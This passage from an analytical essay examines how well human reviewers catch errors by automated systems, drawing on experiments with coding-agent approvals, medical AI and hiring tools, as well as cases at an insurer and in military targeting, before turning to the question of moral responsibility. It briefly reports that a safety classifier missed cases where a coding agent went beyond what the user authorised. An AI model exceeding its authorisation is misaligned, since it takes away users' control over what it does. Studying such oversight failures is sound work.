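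The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her employer's data. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the people who had already passed 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

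*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a test on 10,000 actions from employees' real work. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic conceded there that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

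Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The article that presents the experiment promotes auto mode, which lets the company's agents work longer without interruption. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it entirely believable that constant requests for confirmation make people careless. He notes that the classifier would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

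These weaknesses make the exact figure uncertain, but they probably do not overturn the main result. The commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easy to catch. Even if programmers caught them three times as often on their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

More effort does not always help reviewers catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they were much better at finding the defects in some tasks than in others. An office therefore cannot judge how often its reviewers catch errors by asking how confident they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch an agent's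 errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and need to supervise it while it works.

### Doctors and a failing system

Expertise gives some protection against a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

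In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system that used to work well begins to fail. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI's suggestions were 90% correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

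The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians caught 58% of the system's errors in that block. Random guessing would have caught 50%. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

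Half the physicians had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. Sterz and colleagues discuss this as a remedy for anchoring, but it did not help here. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so this is better evidence that the remedy failed than that it does harm.

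The physicians probably failed because they doubted themselves more than the machine. In the group that judged first, their initial answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, but they became less confident in them, and this confidence fell before their trust in the system did. A clerk could likewise conclude from the file that the family is at home, see a high risk score, and decide that she must have missed something.

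Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. The drop to zero was also unrealistic. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, and we can't easily tell how much this mismatch affected the answers. But a real fault would often be subtler, and so perhaps even harder to notice.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the person and the machine together should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. While the system worked well, the physicians scored 81% and the system scored 90%, so they missed the first standard. Once the system began to fail, they missed the second, because they would have done better without it.

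### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

Lawmakers often count on human reviewers to correct a system's bias as well as its mistakes. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require, and Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot. American judges, for example, often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green warned that such policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors onto junior staff.

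Green's evidence came mainly from older and simpler systems, but several later experiments support the same pessimism. In one by Wilson and colleagues, described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), 528 people screened job applications with simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of certain races, and they followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people without AI chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates, so the bias seems to have come from the AI.

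A reviewer can also overrule a system often without correcting its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone. Others had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

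The participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. On their own they had favoured women, but with the discriminatory system they favoured men. Blind deference does not explain this, because they often disagreed with both systems, but their disagreements were not directed at the discrimination. This may be because the researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and following either system would have earned most of them more. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

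*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Sele and Chugunova, whose participants were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If the benefits office reports only that its clerks reject 10% of suggestions, readers therefore learn very little about how well the clerks catch errors. The office would also need to report which suggestions they rejected.

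Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer and a little more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. For each search, an AI system recommended 100 candidates, whom the recruiter could review or ignore before searching the database by hand. Kaya and Bogers scored how likely women in the database were, compared with men, to be on the resulting list, where a score of 1 means parity.

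Where recruiters reviewed the recommendations, the system's top candidates scored 0.71. The recommended candidates they chose to contact scored 0.79, so their review closed a little over a quarter of the gap. After they added candidates from their own searches, the full list scored 0.85. Lists from recruiters who ignored the recommendations and only searched by hand scored 0.81.

The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the two sets of jobs may have differed in other ways. The score also measures whole lists, not whether any particular recommendation was wrong. Still, the recruiters did improve on the machine. Unlike the clerk with two buttons, they could open candidates' full CVs and look for better candidates.

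### When people improve the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations to compare results across different tests. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

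Many of these experiments involved writing or other creative work, so they do not measure catch rates. But a reviewer who caught a system's errors and left its correct answers alone would perform better with the system than the system did alone, and on average the combination did not perform better. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

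The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, offers some evidence about when people help. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 of a standard deviation where people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses were in tasks that required a decision and the gains were in creating content. Both findings are unfavorable for the benefits office, which asks its clerk to make a decision and presumably bought the system because it expected it to outperform her.

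But a person can perform worse than a machine overall and still have information it lacks. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) studied an American child protection agency that receives more reports of abuse and neglect than it can investigate. Their trial covered 4,681 cases. In a random selection of these, the teams deciding which families to visit could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home. In the other cases, the teams decided without a score.

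Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injury by 21%, although the teams investigated no more families than before. They did not simply visit the families with the highest scores. The score came from past records, while the teams also knew what the caller had just reported, and their notes suggest that the score helped them consider the new allegation in light of the family's history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself.

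*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, mentions a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The sample is small, but those judges may have been better at picking out what mattered from information the algorithm lacked.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar difference in knowledge between a scientist and a team of AI agents. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. In three experiments, the scientist detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents were also looking for errors and may have caught some first, so these figures probably understate the share the scientist could have found alone.

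The child protection teams, the Danish recruiters and the experienced staff in HMRC's pilot all had information that the system had not used. They could also do more than accept or refuse a suggestion, or at least had a real choice about what to do next. The child protection teams also had colleagues to argue with. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that the division of work may not be the cause. In the benefits office, the system could search the travel records while the clerk rang the family or checked with an employer. She would then add new evidence, which is more useful than a second opinion on the same flight data.

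### What catch rate to assume

The experiments that come closest to measuring a catch rate gave these results:

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Testers in the experiment by Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary ones | 14% overall, about 5% after 50 prompts |
| Scientist in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | Errors by one group of AI agents | 12%, 12% and 26% |
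| Radiologists in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Physicians in Schlicker and colleagues | Ten wrong suggestions in a row | 58% |

The radiologists' figures count only correct final ratings, so the radiologists may have rejected a few more suggestions without finding the right answer. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but people caught the smallest share of errors when the errors were mixed with a lot of other activity, and the largest share when the system was always wrong. A working benefits system would be much more like the first case. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also cautions that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people carry out oversight at work.

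An office that has not tested its reviewers should not assume that they catch most errors. A prudent guess is that people catch 5% to 20% of errors when they quickly approve a long run of mostly correct suggestions. For trained people who examine each case properly but have no evidence of their own, 20% to 50% is more plausible. Both ranges are rough judgements from a handful of studies. An office could justify a higher figure by giving its staff cases with known answers and counting how many wrong and how many right suggestions they reject.

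If the benefits system makes 100 wrong recommendations a month and clerks catch 15% of them, 85 families go without money they are owed, compared with 50 families if the clerks catch half. Clerks with a good average catch rate can still miss nearly all the errors that affect one group, such as families who came home by ferry and have no payslip on file.

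## What happens to review when outputs multiply

Catch rates also depend on how long reviewers have for each case. Suppose the benefits office now serves a whole country. Its system makes 50,000 recommendations a week, and 2% of them, or 1,000, would stop a payment to a family that is entitled to it. Ten clerks work 35 hours each, so the office has 350 hours a week for review.

### Twenty-five seconds per family

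If the clerks look at every recommendation, they have about 25 seconds for each, assuming they work without breaks or interruptions. Reading a file properly and checking it against other evidence might take ten minutes. The office would need about 238 clerks to spend that long on every family.

With only ten clerks, the managers could have them skim every recommendation. Suppose skimming catches 14% of errors, the rate at which programmers caught a dangerous command in a test by Anthropic. The clerks then stop 140 wrongful suspensions a week, and 860 families lose money they are owed. Alternatively, the clerks could pick 2,100 recommendations at random and spend ten minutes on each. About 42 of these would be wrong. If careful review catches 80% of errors, the clerks stop about 34 wrongful suspensions, and about 966 families lose their money.

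Both catch rates are assumptions. The 80% is higher than any rate in the experiments above, and it depends on the clerks finding evidence the system lacks. The 14% may also be too high, because each clerk would skim 5,000 cases a week and the programmers caught only about 5% after 50 prompts. But even at 5%, skimming would stop 50 errors, more than careful review of the sample would. Skimming does worse only if its catch rate falls below about 3.4%.

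Careful review protects the families in the sample much better, and it gives managers a fair idea of how often the system is wrong, which they could use to change its rules. But about 23 in every 24 families are outside the sample, so careful review does not necessarily protect more people.

The comparison also assumes that the other 47,900 suspensions take effect without review, so no human is in the loop for those families. The office could instead hold those suspensions until a clerk had time to review them. Each week, only about eight families would then wrongly lose money, but the backlog would grow by 47,900 cases.

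### Can the office afford to read the files?

Given these numbers, the office has to choose between the speed for which it bought the system and review slow enough for the clerk to form a judgement.

Slow review may cost less than the dilemma suggests. Suppose the system searched five million records to find its 50,000 suspects. Spending ten minutes on every record would take about 23,800 clerks, so an office that uses 238 clerks to review only the suspects still saves 99% of the labour. If each correct suspension saves £100, the 49,000 correct ones save £4.9 million a week. Paying 238 clerks £1,000 a week each would use less than 5% of that, so the office could afford careful review.

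Careful review becomes unaffordable when it costs more than the decision is worth. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the health insurer Cigna uses a system called PXDX to deny claims. The system checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment. If it is not, the system flags the claim and a company doctor signs the denial.

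Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list, which it estimated would produce over 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna would have lost money on each denial, so careful review would have removed the reason for denying these claims.

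### Do easy cases need only seconds?

Defenders of quick review can reply that many cases are easy. If a claimant writes that she has moved to Spain, the clerk does not need ten minutes to approve the suspension.

Suppose the clerks spend five seconds on each easy case and ten minutes on each hard one. Their 350 hours would cover about 1,700 hard cases and 48,300 easy ones. Only 1,000 recommendations are wrong, so the clerks could in principle read all of those carefully. But this works only if the office can tell which cases are hard, and to do that well it has to know what the screen leaves out. The family who came home by ferry would look like an easy case, because the screen shows a flight out, no flight back and nothing to contradict the recommendation.

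Cigna makes a similar reply in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients. The company says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It argues that they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. Comparing two codes with a policy does take less time than reading a patient's history.

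According to company documents obtained by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months through its PXDX system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but its statement in the filing gives no other figure. If the documents are right, the doctors did not have time for even the brief check Cigna describes.

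One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though documenting one would normally require a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been justified. Cigna's system had treated his claim as a simple one, and a second review helped only when the reviewer was independent and considered whether he had needed the test.

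The patients suing Cigna point out that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, because they used the algorithm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that interpretation in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

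In that ruling, the judge considered only what the patients had alleged and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. He let the claim for breach of fiduciary duty continue but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six named patients lacked standing. Another withdrew in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two.

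The court has not yet decided the case. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, both sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The filing gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date. By the time of the filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, shared with a parallel case in Connecticut, so a trial may establish how long the doctors spent on each claim.

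### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Armies have more reason to hurry than insurers do, since a target may move or shoot back, but their mistakes kill people. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six anonymous intelligence officers who had worked with a system called Lavender. It searches surveillance data for people who resemble known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, for example because they belong to certain chat groups or often change phones.

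Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer summarise the allegations about the Lavender system in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024). In the first weeks of the war, the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's results were wrong. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, and often checked only that the target was male. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which introduces the original investigation, adds that officers did not have to find out why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

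At 20 seconds each, ten officers could check all 37,000 names in about 21 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those names were wrong. An officer who checks only the target's sex can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who has nothing to do with Hamas. One source said Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If so, some of the most likely errors were men this check could not have cleared, however carefully the officers did it.

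The Israeli military disputes this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It also says its procedures comply with the laws of war. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe such tools as a preliminary step, after which senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine the suggestions. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject them.

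The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tries to reconcile the two accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?*. He thinks the military describes how the process should work and the anonymous officers describe how it worked in practice. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. He calculates from the military's own announcements that it struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of bombing. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently.

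Elliott's numbers are less damning than he suggests. Ten lawyers reviewing 36 targets an hour have nearly 17 minutes for each, more than the careful clerk takes. That may be enough time to read a summary of the case against someone, but probably not to test the intelligence behind it and work out who else is in the building. The 20-second figure is for intelligence officers, so a lawyer could have spent much longer on the same name. Public evidence does not show how many of Lavender's suggestions reached a lawyer.

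A former military lawyer, replying to Elliott below the article, objects that not every target needs a legal review and that readers should treat anonymous sources with caution. But he also says he took part in thousands of these reviews, and that several times his concerns prevented a strike that would undoubtedly have killed civilians. His experience is a good argument for giving reviewers time, even if armies cannot always do so.

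### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used a different system, Maven, when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as Palantir software that puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map. It marks possible targets and can rank the aircraft or other weapons available to strike them. According to CSIS, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later spoke of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

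Outsiders cannot calculate how long reviewers spent on each target from a total of a thousand targets in a day. That total averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once, and staff may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. Outsiders would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets and when.

It is also unclear how much of the target selection the AI did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS says only that Maven helped to strike them, and that help could range from identifying targets to finding aircraft with enough fuel. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of the system's output.

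Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. Stanley likewise said that a human always analyses the situation. Both describe a person in the loop, but so do the accounts of Lavender and PXDX. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, however, says that officers "supposedly" review every target and that they may come to rely too much on the system.

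CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without making judgements worse. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Maven's first director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a machine did all the collecting, they could work about 33 times faster and still think about each target for as long as before.

This is the best answer to the dilemma, and it applies to the benefits office too. Suppose a clerk spends ten minutes on each file, eight of them opening different databases. If software put the payroll, school and travel records on one screen, she could make the same judgement in two minutes. That would cut the number of clerks the office needs from 238 to about 48, which is still nearly five times as many as it has.

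It is harder to say whether the US military kept as much time for judgement. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. If Cukor's 3% is taken literally, 2,000 people spent the equivalent of 60 people's time on analysis, so a cell of 20 would have only a third as much time for it. Cukor's percentages are surely too rough to rely on heavily, but his explanation cannot account for a hundredfold cut in staff.

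Software that collects data for a reviewer can leave out the fact she needs. On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. The building had been part of the naval base next door until a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation found that the United States was responsible and that officers had set the coordinates using outdated data.

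Later reports suggest that people in the military had the information to prevent the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, that others missed a note, and that computer systems did not exchange information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, based on three sources, that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

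AI's role in the error is less certain. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline mentions only AI. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

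An officer who studied the outdated record for ten minutes would still have seen a military building. The analyst's note could have warned the officer in seconds if it had been on the screen. Without the note, someone would have had to look at the site again to catch the error, and an army that aims to hit 1,000 targets in a day has little time to recheck old entries.

### What an override rate can show

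Figures from some public agencies show how often staff overrule a system. Clerks in Poland's job centres changed their system's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, while the experienced staff in HMRC's pilot dropped 12% of the matches. These rates alone do not show that the Polish clerks were rubber-stamping while the British staff were not.

The figures alone do not support that conclusion, since even careful staff rarely need to overrule an accurate system. Three imaginary teams, each with 50,000 recommendations of which 1,000 are wrong, show how little the override rate reveals:

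| Team | Recommendations rejected | Wrong ones among them | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and rejects only when sure | 500 (1%) | 500 | 50% |
| Rejects one in 100 at random | 500 (1%) | 10 | 1% |
| Rejects 14 in 100 at random | 7,000 (14%) | 140 | 14% |

The first two teams have the same override rate, but one stops 50 times as many errors as the other. The third team reads no files and stops as many errors as the clerks who skim everything, but it also rejects 6,860 correct recommendations. A team's catch rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of correct recommendations it rejects.

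In Poland, the stronger evidence of rubber-stamping was that clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors. HMRC's 12% override rate shows that staff disagreed with some matches, but not how many wrong matches they let through. No override rate is available for Cigna, because ProPublica found how many denials the doctors signed but not how many they refused to sign.

To find out how well its clerks review, the office has to check what they approved as well as what they rejected. Suppose they rejected 500 of the 50,000 recommendations, and an investigation later finds that 250 of the rejected recommendations were wrong. The office then investigates 1,000 approved recommendations, chosen at random, and finds 15 errors. That suggests about 740 errors among the 49,500 approvals, so the clerks caught 250 of about 990 errors, or about 25%. The investigators must use evidence that the clerks did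 not have, such as a call to the family, or they will miss the same errors.

Records of how the clerks work would help explain the result. Clerks who spend five seconds on most files and ten minutes on a few are probably sorting easy cases from hard ones, while clerks who spend 25 seconds on every file and never open the attachments probably are not. The office could also check whether the clerks reject more recommendations when the system gets worse. If a faulty update doubles the number of wrong recommendations and the clerks reject no more than before, their decisions are not responding to the families' circumstances.

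Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX denial. Families who cannot pay their rent may be more persistent, but if they appealed at the same rate, only 43 of the 860 families whom the skimming clerks failed each week would contact the office. Managers who counted only successful appeals would believe their system was wrong in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

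## Whether approving an unread suggestion makes a person responsible

Suppose the family who came home by ferry are among those who lose their money this week. The only evidence of their return is a payment to a ferry company on the third page of a bank statement in their file. A clerk approved the suspension, and she could be any of four people:

- The hasty clerk could have spent ten minutes on the file, but spent 25 seconds because she wanted to leave early.
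- The clerk with a quota had to close 5,000 cases that week or lose her job, which left her 25 seconds for each.
- The clerk who protested had the same quota. She wrote to her manager that nobody could check files at that speed, and he told her to carry on.
- The careful clerk had ten minutes, read the whole file, and missed the ferry payment among several hundred others.

The family is equally badly off whichever of them it was, and the office's records show the same click.

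### Approval as an act

The simplest argument for holding the clerk responsible is that she stopped the payment:

1. The payment would not have stopped without her approval.
2. She approved freely, knowing that approval stops a payment.
3. Anyone who freely and knowingly causes a harm is responsible for it.

Premise 1 is true of all four clerks. Premise 2 is true of the hasty clerk and the careful clerk, and more or less true of the other two, who could have refused but might have lost their jobs. But premise 3 requires the clerk to know about the harm, and she did not know that the family was entitled to the money. The argument therefore shows that she helped cause the harm, and perhaps that she owes the family an explanation, but not that she is to blame.

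One reply is that the clerk is to blame because she knew how often the recommendations were wrong. If 2% of them are wrong and she approves 5,000 unread, she will wrongly stop about 100 payments. She can't plead ignorance because she doesn't know which 100, just as the killer in Himmelreich's example can't plead ignorance because his machine picks its victim at random.

But knowingly taking a risk is wrong only if there was something better to do. Suppose the clerk cannot read the file and must either approve or reject the suggestion. Approving is right 98% of the time, so rejecting would be better only if a wrongful suspension were more than 49 times as bad as a wrongful payment. For a family facing eviction it might be, but for most families the ratio is probably lower. A clerk with no time to read may therefore be doing the best she can when she approves a suggestion unread.

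The hasty clerk had the better option of opening the file. If she is to blame, it is because she didn't open it, and that choice is not part of the first argument.

### Measuring the clerk's influence

Some people contribute more to an outcome than others, and Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a human's share. They ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once you know what the machine recommended:

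Responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For two possible outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the average entropy of the outcome for someone who knows the machine's output. A score of 0 means the machine's output completely determines the outcome, and a score of 1 means it gives no information about it.

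The benefits clerks see only recommendations to suspend, so an easier first example is a system that recommends "suspend" in half of all cases and "keep paying" in the other half. A clerk overrides a random 3% of each kind of recommendation.

- Before you know the recommendation, both outcomes are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit.
- Once you know it, the outcome will match it with probability 0.97 and differ from it with probability 0.03. H(Z|Y) is therefore −0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97, or about 0.19 bits.
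- Dividing 0.19 by 1 gives a score of about 0.19.

This clerk scores 0.19 without having read a single file. A colleague who read every file and overrode only the wrong recommendations, which happened to be 3% of each kind, would also score 0.19, because the measure depends on how often the outcome differs from the recommendation, not on why. A clerk who ignored the system and tossed a coin would get the maximum score of 1, while one who checked every case thoroughly and always agreed because the system was always right would score 0.

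The measure thus captures influence, not judgement. Douer and Meyer present it as a measure of causal responsibility, and assume only that meaningful human control requires some causal responsibility. A score near 0 can still be a useful sign that a person who formally has the last word makes hardly any difference.

They show how this can happen with a model of a weapon operator who makes the best possible use of her own observations and the machine's. Once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is to the difference between targets and other objects, her score falls below 20%. Her score is the same whether she is in the loop or on the loop, because the model ignores time and assumes that she always acts on her decision. It rises if she and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, because the machine's advice then serves her aims less well. With a machine three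 times as sensitive as she is, such a difference raises her score from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

The score is an average over many cases, so it doesn't measure how much the clerk contributed to this family's suspension. A low score doesn't excuse anyone either. If the hasty clerk and the clerk with a quota approve everything they see, both score 0, but the hasty clerk scores 0 because she chose not to use her influence.

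### Choosing not to know

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a cyclist appears in front of him. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink before driving. The second argument treats the clerk in the same way, as having derivative responsibility:

1. When she clicked "approve", she did not know that the family was at home.
2. She did not know because of something she had done, or failed to do, earlier.
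3. She had control over that earlier choice and could have foreseen that it would lead to errors of this kind.
4. A person who culpably puts herself in such a position is responsible for the harm that follows.

In a 1983 article on culpable ignorance, the philosopher Holly Smith called the earlier choice a "benighting act" because it leaves a person in the dark. In her example, a doctor who has not kept up with his medical journals gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes. He meant well. Is he to blame for the injury, or only for neglecting his reading? Another doctor may have neglected his journals just as badly but never treated such a baby. If we blame the first doctor more, we seem to be blaming him for bad luck, which is a reason to doubt premise 4.

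Luck matters much less when a person makes thousands of decisions. A doctor may get through a whole career without meeting the case he failed to read about. But a clerk who approves 5,000 suggestions a week without reading them is practically certain to cut off some families who are entitled to benefits. Luck affects only which families lose them, so she can hardly say that she was unlucky.

Another philosopher, Manuel Vargas, doubts that premise 3 is true as often as people assume. He describes Jeff, a teenager who sets out to become more like the boys who are popular with girls. Those boys happen to be jerks, and Jeff becomes one too. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off rudely and sees nothing wrong with it. Most of us would blame Jeff, but at fifteen he could not have foreseen that his plan would lead to this, so tracing his conduct back to that plan does not explain why he is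 to blame.

Some clerks are more like Jeff than like the drunk driver. A clerk might start with 200 files a week and learn to skim as the number grows, until she no longer notices she is doing it. It would be hard to find a moment when she chose to skim and could foresee where it would lead. The hasty clerk is an easier case, because she decided to skip the file a few seconds before she clicked. She could not have known which family she would harm, but a drunk driver also does not know which cyclist he will hit.

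The clerk with a quota did not choose to have only 25 seconds per file. She is more like a lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel because his employer makes him work for sixteen hours. We may blame him a little for not pulling over, but we blame the employer much more. The clerk has a better excuse, because the driver can prevent the harm by stopping, but if she resigns, the office will give her quota to somebody else.

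The clerk's protest is harder to assess. It shows that she cared about the families, and it gave her manager information he needed. But it also shows that she foresaw the errors and carried on. A soldier who objects to an order to shoot prisoners and then shoots them is still to blame. The clerk's case is different because each suspension she approved was probably correct, and because her manager, not she, had the authority to decide how much risk of error the office should accept. By warning him, she did most of what her job required. She would have no such excuse if she had seen the ferry payment and approved the suspension anyway to keep up with her quota.

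The careful clerk made no earlier choice that caused her ignorance, so her mistake can't be traced back to one. If careful review catches 80% of errors, most of the people who miss the rest will have done nothing wrong.

### Signing a blank cheque

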